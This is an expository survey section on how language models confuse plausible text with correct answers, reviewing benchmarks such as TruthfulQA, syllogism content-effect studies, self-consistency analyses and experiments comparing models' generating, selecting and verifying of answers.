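| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

Michaelov and colleagues paired possible endings with impossible ones and counted how often a model gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The impossible sentences all give an object a role that only a living being can have. They used 154 English sentence pairs for each comparison and list results for 40 base models. The table labels each comparison with its ending from the example above.

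| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range across models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% | 98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% | 97.4% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% | 79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% | 79.4% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% | 31.0% |

In the last row, every model scores below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A score of 31% therefore means that something raises the probability the model gives to the wrong sentence. Michaelov and colleagues attribute this to relatedness, because "medication" fits a sentence about curing disease and "guest" doesn't. The pattern also appeared in Mandarin, where accuracy on this comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

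Larger models didn't do better. Michaelov and colleagues tracked ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. Accuracy generally rose on the other comparisons, but it never rose above chance on the comparison between "guest" and "medication". Gemma 2 9B had the lowest score in the table, while the older Gemma 7B scored 41.3%.

Word frequency explains part of these results. Accuracy was higher when the possible word was common and lower when the impossible word was common, although relatedness still had an effect after adjusting for frequency. The experiment also tested only base models and one kind of impossibility. It doesn't show that a model would answer "yes" if someone asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

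The models' ranking may even be correct as a prediction of text. A base model estimates what people write, and people write almost nothing about cures discovered by guests or by medications. The ranking would be correct if a writer's slip or a figure of speech is more likely to produce "medication" than "guest". However, a benchmark would use the ranking to judge what can happen, and for that purpose it is still wrong.

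The score on a benchmark of this kind depends on its mix of items. If 90% of the items resembled doctor against stamp and 10% resembled guest against medication, Llama 3.1 8B would score about 93%. If the items were split evenly, it would score about 66%. How strongly a high probability supports an answer therefore depends on how often the test's true option is also the typical one, and the overall score doesn't show how often that is.

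*PROBELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) studied statements that were likely but not yet true. Its example is the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who had played for a Spanish club since 2007 and became a Spanish citizen on 26 July 2011. For a model whose training data ends the day before, "Marcelo is Spanish" is false but a good guess. Yuan and colleagues collected facts that people added to the database Wikidata after a model's training data ended. The model then ranked each fact by perplexity against ten less plausible alternatives. Among the ten models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters, those with higher factual accuracy weren't always better at this ranking, which suggests that recalling what is true and estimating what is likely are partly separate abilities.

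### Falsehoods that people often write

"Guest" and "medication" are both rare endings, but with common misconceptions, the false answer may be the one people write most often, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood under the distribution of the training text. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to provoke such answers. One question is about what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from the smallest GPT-3 model they tested was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the answer from the largest was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

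The best model was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. When answers also had to be informative, GPT-3 scored 21% and the participant 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model of the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a larger model predicts its training text better, including the misconceptions in it. To test whether large models were instead confused by an odd style in the questions, they wrote questions with the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on these. But the question selection did make GPT-3's own score look worse,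 because 437 of the 817 questions were left after Lin and colleagues discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which uses probabilities directly. Let T be the set of true reference answers to a question x and F the set of false ones. The score is the share of probability that goes to the true answers:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in T} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in T \cup F} P(y \mid x)}$$

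No model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models again did worse. The written answers showed the same trend, which suggests that it doesn't come from how people graded them. But the formula doesn't correct for length, so it favours short myths over long, careful corrections.

These results describe models from 2021, most of which had learned only to imitate text. Lin and colleagues predicted that other training objectives would improve truthfulness more than size would. The LLM Stats leaderboard lists TruthfulQA scores for 17 more recent models, with an average of 0.589. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct has the highest score, 0.775. We can't compare these scores directly with the 58% above because the benchmark has several versions and scoring methods.

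High scores today are also harder to interpret. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that TruthfulQA's questions have got into training data (contamination). A model may also be able to pick the true answer by its style, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses such clues with false answers that include exactly two negations and one hedge but still assert the myth.

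A newer benchmark, AA-Omniscience, measures a related problem, how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In early 2026 its developer, Artificial Analysis, reported the lowest rate, 0%, for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus with reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the most correct answers, at 56%, but wasn't among the three models with the lowest rates. Although these questions don't target misconceptions, the results suggest that knowing more facts doesn't by itself stop a model from stating a plausible guess as fact.

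### Plausible conclusions and valid arguments

Logic problems separate typicality from correctness more clearly, because an argument can be valid even if its premises and conclusion are all false. One example is the syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion) "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." Assuming that canines exist, the conclusion follows from the premises, although no dog is a cat.

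Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. They asked ten instruction-tuned and reasoning models whether each argument was valid. The models wrote their verdicts, so this experiment is about judgements rather than log-likelihoods. These are the accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-32B, an instruction-tuned model, when it answered at once and when it first reasoned step by step:

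| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Answering at once, the model accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but rejected 39% of valid arguments with a false one. Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise this in a number called the content effect. If A is accuracy on a group of arguments:

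$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

A content effect of 0 means that the truth of the conclusion has no influence on average, and 1 means that it fully determines the verdict. For the immediate answers in the table, the two differences, 0.391 and 0.305, average to a content effect of 0.348. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with written reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the effect, though not for every model. Qwen3-32B had the smallest effect for immediate answers, and it stayed at about 0.06 with reasoning.

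*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both humans and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic.

To find out where the mistake comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. They subtracted the average activations just before the answer "invalid" from the average just before "valid", which gives a direction in the model's internal space that represents validity. They did the same for "true" and "false" in a separate task. Directions that match exactly have a cosine similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. The similarity between validity and truth was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models they discuss in most detail, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two control concepts.

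This overlap affects the models' answers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the truth direction while a model was judging an argument, its verdict on validity often flipped. Across models and prompts, greater overlap correlated with a larger content effect. The researchers suggest that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, but they haven't tested this against training data. Written reasoning improved the answers without significantly reducing the overlap, so it may compensate for the overlap instead of removing it.

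Training for the task can remove the effect. The SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition asked systems to judge syllogisms regardless of their content. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system trained on rule-generated syllogisms that reached 100% accuracy with no content effect on three of the four subtasks. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a small reasoning model translates each argument into formal logic and a theorem prover checks it. Accuracy was about 95% on most subtasks. Both systems are specialised, so their results don't show that a general model has stopped using plausibility as a clue.

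The competition's ranking exaggerates small differences. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which accuracy is in percent and the content effect in percentage points:

$$\text{ranking score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

On the fourth subtask, the HABIB_TAZ system had an accuracy of 89.06% and a content effect of 2.89 points, which gives a ranking score of only 37.8.

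### Nested sentences

Plausibility can also influence how a model identifies who did what in a sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." The sentences have up to six levels, and each extra level adds a noun and a verb. The implausible versions pair nouns with unlikely actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Both versions have the same grammar, so a model that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

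The 9,720 questions are easy, medium or hard. Easy ones ask who did what. Medium ones ask how many participants there are, or refer to a participant only by its role, as in "What did the entity that was chased do?" Hard ones ask about causes and consequences. The table shows percent accuracy at the sixth level for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning.

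| Questions | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

On the easy questions, plausibility raised accuracy by 38 points without reasoning and by about 3 with it. At the first level, where the grammar is simple, plausibility raised accuracy by only 4 points even without reasoning. The model seems to have relied more on typical associations as the grammar became harder to follow. On the medium questions, however, a gap of 13 points appeared only when Claude reasoned, because its accuracy rose more on the plausible sentences.

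Plausible content can also lower models' scores. One type of hard question asks about the consequence of a participant's involvement. Without reasoning, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 14.8% on these questions for plausible sentences and 20.4% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models followed familiar associations to a wrong answer instead of tracing the chain of events.

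The two sets of sentences differ in more than plausibility. The implausible ones contain more unusual phrases, such as "trumpeted at" and "pedaled past", which may make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes how often the words occur together, and argue that this is part of what makes language plausible. Their comparison with people is too small to support firm conclusions, because it had only 24 participants, who each read one sentence.

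### Agreement among sampled answers

With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer depends on the chain of reasoning before it. If r is a chain of reasoning and a is a final answer to question x, then:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

There are too many possible reasoning chains to add up all their probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate each answer's total by sampling several responses and counting how often the answer appears. Counting answers also avoids surface form competition, as long as the grader recognises different wordings of the same answer. A common method, self-consistency, takes the most frequent answer. It assumes that a model that can't solve the problem will make different mistakes each time, so agreement suggests correctness.

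Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this assumption with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch written reasoning on or off in these models, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. The models answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two different wrong responses give the same answer. If n responses are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is:

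$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)}$$

Suppose five of the eight responses are wrong, three giving 12 and two giving 15. Then C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

The average of C rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, two models on five benchmarks. These are three of them:

| Benchmark and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), 8 billion | 0.379 | 0.509 |
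| AIME (harder competition mathematics), 32 billion | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, four options), 8 billion | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Two matching answers are therefore weaker evidence against a mistake when the models reason. The increase remained when Althoubi used only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. It appeared in all nine comparisons with enough such problems, though these aren't independent because they come from just two models of one family. This result makes it less likely that the increase arises only because reasoning models fail on harder problems, which might produce the same wrong answer with or without reasoning.

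The practical harm is small, because reasoning also prevents many errors. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement also remains a strong signal of correctness. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without. On the other four benchmarks together, the figures were about 81% and 87%.

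The log-probability of the final answer is less dependable. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including this one. For the smaller model, a higher log-probability raised the predicted chance of a correct answer without reasoning but lowered it with reasoning. For the larger model, it lowered that chance in both modes, though only slightly without reasoning. Since the formula also includes agreement and length, these results don't show what the log-probability would predict by itself. Althoubi's explanation is that the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final answer. The log-probability then measures how firmly the model has settled on that answer, which it can do just as firmly when the answer is wrong.

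## Can a model pick the right response to a text it could have written?

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that models were often bad at recognising good answers, even when they could write them. In one experiment, GPT-4 read that Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink. Asked why, it wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the day's frustrations. But when it had to choose between "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it picked "go to the bar". In a 2026 test, however, reasoning models usually preferred the correct answer to a weak one they had written themselves. These experiments used different wrong options and baselines, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

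### A comparison with people

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, use the Austin example to illustrate a hypothesis about models and people:

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

Here t is a task, g is a score for generating answers, u is a score for understanding them, and ε is a reasonably large margin. One way to measure u is by selection. The hypothesis is then that a person who writes answers as good as a model's will be clearly better than the model at selecting the right one.

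The hypothesis can hold even if a model selects better than it writes. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, and the person selects the right option 98% of the time and the model 88%. The hypothesis holds because the model selects 10 points worse than the person.

West and colleagues' experiments with images show the same pattern. The image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63% of the prompts in one set. CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, chose the matching picture from two candidates 79% of the time, and people did so 100% of the time. West and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis, assuming that ordinary people couldn't make such pictures themselves.

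### Writing an answer and selecting one

In the summer of 2023, the main experiment with text tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. Each task had two versions. In the generative version, the model wrote a response, and three crowd workers voted on whether it was acceptable. In the selective version, the model chose from a list that included the dataset's reference answer.

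West and colleagues also scored people on both versions. Crowd workers did the selective version. For the generative version, workers graded the reference answers, which other people had written when the datasets were made.

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at generating responses but worse at selecting them, and on 7 of those datasets both models did. Workers who compared GPT-4's responses directly with the human ones often preferred GPT-4's because they were longer, more elegant or more informative.

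The choice of wrong options had a large effect on the results. XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries, has no wrong options, so West and colleagues made easy and hard ones. The easy ones were summaries of other articles. For the hard ones, they replaced up to two names or other entities in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered text. GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy and 19% of the time when they were hard. People did well with both.

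Random guessing among the four options would get 25%, so something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries. It may have missed the changed names and preferred the style of the hard distractors, which GPT-4 had written, to that of the correct summary, which a person had written. The experiment can't separate a failure to check facts from a preference for GPT-4's own style.

### Choosing a response to the model's own text

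In a second design, the model first writes the context and then has to choose the response that fits it. This is the closest test of whether a model can pick the right response to a text it could have written, because it did write the text. West and colleagues used three datasets:

| Dataset | What the model receives | What it writes | What it then selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual+ | A line of dialogue | The conversation leading up to it | The best next line |
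| HellaSwag | A sentence | The passage before it | The best continuation |
| XSUM | A summary | An article | The best summary |

The selection test used only generated texts that people had judged correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still made frequent mistakes, and people were consistently more accurate on the same texts.

GPT-4 may write a conversation that could naturally continue in two ways, but only the line it started from counts as correct. People scored higher against the same answer key, so this ambiguity can't fully explain the model's lower score.

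West and colleagues also questioned GPT-4 about stories it had written, and some of the mistakes they list are debatable. In one story, three friends decide to build a house after years of "sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, then sketches a two-storey country house. GPT-4 answered that the story mentions Bob sketching the house once. West and colleagues mark this as wrong because Bob had sketched many designs over the years. They chose these examples to show errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often GPT-4 misreads its own stories.

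Across 13 types of strict formal constraints, GPT-4 was often better at saying whether its text followed the rules than at following them. One prompt asks for a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math". Satisfying all of a prompt's rules at once is hard, though each is easy to check on its own.

### Are the scores comparable?

West and colleagues' generation and selection scores measure different things. A worker scoring a generated reply judges whether it is acceptable, which is close to what this report calls a plausible continuation. In the selection test, only one particular answer counts as correct. A model can also earn points by guessing in a selection test, but almost none in a writing test. So a model that scores 90% at writing and 80% at selecting isn't necessarily worse at selecting.

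Comparing models with people partly solves this, because both took the same selection test. But the two human scores come from different groups, the dataset writers and the crowd workers. The hypothesis is about a person who writes as well as GPT-4, and West and colleagues never measured how well such a person selects answers.

The human selection scores are also majority votes of three workers, who came from a pool of 130 that had passed a qualification round. If each worker is right 80% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

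$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

West and colleagues sampled the models' answers at random according to the models' probabilities, with no such vote. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from pooling answers. The lack of a vote is unlikely to explain GPT-4's drop to 19% on XSUM, because a vote among answers that are usually wrong tends to be wrong too.

Another problem is that the selection test always treats the reference answer as correct. But when a model beats people at generating, workers must have rejected some of the reference answers. On those items, a model could lose a point for avoiding an answer that the workers found unacceptable.

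The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-4 could write convincing responses and still fail to identify subtle errors in a list of options. It is weaker evidence for a general law about models and people. West and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for reproducing text by many authors, which favours answers that are "distributionally correct rather than individually correct". This explanation fits the distinction between plausible and correct answers, but they didn't test it.

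### Choosing among one's own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) compared each model with itself rather than with people. The question matters for self-improvement because a model that can recognise its best answers can learn from them without outside feedback.

The model first writes several answers to a question. One of them, chosen at random, determines the generation score, S_gen. The model then sees all the answers and chooses the best, which determines the selection score, S_disc. Jiang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

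$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

They tested 14 models on GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses to instructions from 0 to 10. The average difference was −0.76 points on GSM8K, −0.99 on TriviaQA, +0.06 on TruthfulQA and −0.06 on MT-Bench's smaller scale. In only 2 of 56 tests was selection significantly better than generation. These are some of the percentages, with the generation score first:

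| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (base) | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

The generation score is what a random choice among the model's answers would get. A difference of zero therefore means the model chose among its own answers no better than chance, which is a worse result than "no better at selecting than at generating" suggests.

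However, the method can only detect selection ability on questions where the model wrote both right and wrong answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model gets every answer right on 700, every answer wrong on 200, and half of them right on 100. Choosing at random scores 75% on average, and choosing perfectly scores 80%. A model that selects correctly on 60 of the 100 mixed questions scores 76%, a gain of one point over chance. Unless we know the number of mixed questions, we can't tell whether a gain of 0.7 points reflects weak selection or little room to improve.

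Formatting also partly explains the low averages. If a model didn't reply with a valid option number, it got the score of its worst answer. LLaMA-2 7B failed to give one on 25.8% of TriviaQA questions, which probably explains much of its 17-point drop. When Jiang and colleagues let it write out its chosen answer instead, its selection score rose from 20.2% to 29.3%. Without this model, the average difference on TriviaQA is about +0.2 instead of −0.99.

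Stronger models tended to do better. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and the two LLaMA-3 70B models, 14 of the 15 differences were positive, though all were small. This fits West and colleagues' expectation that weaker models would show a larger gap.

Jiang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 Chat models more solved examples, or examples with written reasoning, but neither helped consistently. Two Flan models did gain 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. These models had learned to fill gaps in text instead of always predicting the next token, so Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training contributes to the problem. They warn, however, that the Flan models' training data also differed.

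### Are a model's own answers unusually hard distractors?

A model's wrong answers are mistakes to which it already assigns a high probability. Suppose a model writes "Sydney" three times and "Canberra" once when asked for Australia's capital. Choosing among these four answers at random gives a 25% chance of being right, but a model that chooses its most frequent answer will pick Sydney. Choosing the most frequent answer helps on questions where most of the model's answers are right. These gains and losses can cancel out, leaving the model about as accurate as random choice even though its choices are far from random.

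Jiang and colleagues tested how much the wrong answers matter. They replaced each wrong answer on TriviaQA with the correct answer to a different question, and multiplied or divided the wrong number on GSM8K by 100. Selection improved on both, and on TriviaQA it became much better than generation. Whether a model looks better at selecting or at generating therefore depends on the wrong answers it is offered, just as GPT-4's score on XSUM did.

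The original test is still fair, because a model that is supposed to improve using its own judgement has to choose among the answers it actually writes, including the tempting wrong ones. But the result is weaker evidence about a benchmark whose distractors come from elsewhere.

Later reasoning models were more useful as selectors. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, reports that having a reasoning model compare summaries of several solutions and choose one gave modestly higher accuracy than majority voting. Majority voting is harder to beat than the random choice Jiang and colleagues used, because it already exploits the model's tendency to repeat correct answers. *GenSelect* (2025), which develops the method, found no significant benefit from showing the selector the complete reasoning instead of a summary.

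Models still often selected wrong solutions. To create training data, the competition team had the reasoning model QwQ-32B make a million selections from groups of 2 to 16 solutions. After they removed the cases where it chose a wrong solution, 565,000 were left. We can't judge this success rate without knowing how many solutions in each group were correct.

### True historical answers against the model's own

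*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models can recognise a better answer than the one they wrote. Its benchmark tests how well models write from the perspective of a particular time and place. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, and the correct answers nearly always come from the texts.

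One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The context is a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, so the correct answer is that Indians themselves took the lead. A distractor from an 1882 colonial report credits Macaulay instead. That answer is also authentic, but it doesn't fit Basu's perspective.

Models write their answers freely, and a Claude model grades them. On 520 questions, an answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good as the true one. The other 346 allow partial credit. For these, the judge compares the answer with each true answer and distractor. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles chess ratings, turns the results into a strength θ for each answer:

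$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Underwood and colleagues then convert strengths into scores, setting the score for an average true answer at 0.9. In one example, GPT-4o had to answer as a U.S. Army engineer in 1861 and say whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. It wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which sounds like hindsight. Its answer had a strength of −1.65 and a score of 0.159. The weaker of two true answers had a strength of 1.40, so the formula gives GPT-4o's answer about a 5% chance of beating it.

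Recent models do well on most of the benchmark but are weaker at longer writing. The table shows scores out of 100. For the last column, a trained classifier measures how closely a model's prose resembles writing from the period.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Longer writing | Knowledge and inference | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 24.0 |
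| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 23.7 |

Underwood and colleagues tested whether models could recognize the weaknesses in their own answers. For every answer that had scored below 0.5, they asked the model that wrote it to choose between that answer and the true one. The reasoning models chose the true answer 71% to 84% of the time, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

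This shows that the models had information they hadn't used when writing. But the test is easier than Jiang and colleagues' in one respect, because it includes only answers that a judge had already rated as weak. It also partly measures how often the model agrees with the Claude judge. If language models tend to share preferences, the two would sometimes agree even where those preferences are mistaken.

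The true answer may also stand out for its style, since a person wrote it and a model wrote the alternative. In informal trials, Underwood and colleagues found that leading models were very good at telling human passages from model-written ones. Claude Opus 5 identified one fake description of a dress partly because it named no fabrics and ended with a vague compliment. A model could choose the true answer because it sounds human, without knowing whether its content is right. That is partly legitimate on this benchmark, where sounding like the period is part of the task, but it would be a shortcut on a test of facts or mathematics.

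Recognising the passages from training data is a less likely explanation. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors and asked four models to fill in unusual names missing from passages in the source books. The models got none of the 240 attempts right.

Underwood and colleagues describe their result as at odds with West and colleagues' findings. It conflicts with the looser claim that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand. But it doesn't test the formal hypothesis, because no people took the benchmark. Reasoning models could select better than they write and still select worse than people who write equally well.

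### Reasoning training or the type of task?

Underwood and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal. Imitating historical writing may be unusually easy to criticise and hard to do, or reasoning training may have changed the balance between writing and selecting. The experiments so far differ in too many ways to settle this:

| Models and dataset | Alternatives to the correct answer | Expected from guessing | Result |
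|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | Summaries of other articles | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-4, XSUM | GPT-4's summaries of altered articles | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4-turbo, TriviaQA | The model's other answers, right or wrong | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Reasoning models, Chronologic | The model's own low-scoring answers | 50% | 71–84% |

Performance clearly depends on the task. Although GPT-4 wasn't a reasoning model, it was often better at checking whether text followed formal rules than at following them itself. On XSUM, its selection accuracy fell from perfect to below chance when only the distractors changed.

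Performance also depends on the instructions. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gave models questions that contained a mistake, such as one in which Jake holds 561 club cards from a deck. When models were told only to solve the problems, only GPT-4 detected the mistake more than 30% of the time. Models did much better when the prompt hinted at a mistake. When they were asked directly whether the question contained one, some open models did as well as GPT-4 or better. They could detect the mistake but often didn't check for it while answering. Chronologic's forced choice may help in a similar way, because it makes the model compare two answers before choosing one.

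Some evidence also suggests that training improves selection. Reasoning models made useful selections in the mathematics results, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) improved this ability in small reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Training for selection is relatively simple, because developers can check in advance which candidate solutions are correct and reward the model for choosing one of them. Skill at solving problems may also help. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, found that models that are better at mathematics or coding are also better at finding errors in those subjects. This held for models with long and short chains of reasoning.

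But a reasoning model can be useful for selecting answers in one setting and still be poor at catching its own errors in another. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, the model that made the selections for the mathematics competition, flagged its own flawed reasoning on riddles in only 17.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for another model's flawed reasoning.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) is closer to West and colleagues' comparison with people. It tested whether people and reasoning models notice flawed reasoning that leads to a valid answer. People reliably did, but the models tended to accept bad reasoning because they agreed with the answer. The size of the problem varied with the flaw, and the models often overlooked missing or shuffled steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the others, so some developers may already have found ways to train this ability.

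The task and the distractors explain the differences between these experiments better than reasoning training alone, although training probably helps. Chronologic's models differ from GPT-4 in size, data and age, so we can't attribute the whole change to reasoning. A clearer test would switch one model's written reasoning on and off, as Althoubi did when studying repeated errors, and give the model the same pairs of answers each time. Testing West and colleagues' hypothesis would also require people to write and select answers to the same questions.

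## Is judging an answer easier for a model than producing it?

In tests for *The Future of Facts*, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score of basketball games from around 2013 only half the time. But when asked about a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, GPT 5 solved nearly all of the mathematics problems, but gave full marks to almost half of the solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The relative difficulty of judging and producing an answer seems to depend on whether the model has to judge a fact, a final answer or an argument.

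These tests measure verification, so the model sees one candidate instead of a list of alternatives. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges answers.

### Why judging might be easier

To judge a statement, a model only has to choose between two words, such as "true" and "false", but to write an answer it has to get a whole sequence of tokens right, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. *The Future of Facts* compares this to the way people can often recognise a name they can't recall.

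*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes solving a reasoning problem as searching and judging a solution as checking. To solve a problem, the model has to find a chain of deductions that leads from the premises to the conclusion, whereas to judge a solution it only has to check whether the given chain is valid. Checking a completed sudoku is likewise easier than completing one.

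However, a long argument gives the judge many chances to go wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, all sound, and the judge marks each one as wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge rejects the solution 33% of the time, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. A more lenient judge would reject fewer sound solutions but miss more real flaws.

### The link between the two error rates

Kalai and colleagues' theorem, that a base model's error rate in generation is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging, has a precise form. Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| the sizes of these sets. Then:

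$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The generation error is the probability that the model produces a wrong text. The judging error comes from a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random members of E. The verdict on a text is "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above this threshold and the share of training text that lies above it. The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors.

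To see why, suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of the wrong texts. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they add at least a to the generation error. Suppose the judge also rejects a fraction r of the training text. A calibrated model then puts a probability of about r on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to wrong texts. The generation error is therefore at least a + r, minus the two correction terms, while the judging error is (a + r)/2.

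Each birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003 if we ignore replies of "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test must get at least 19.7% of birthdays wrong when it generates them.

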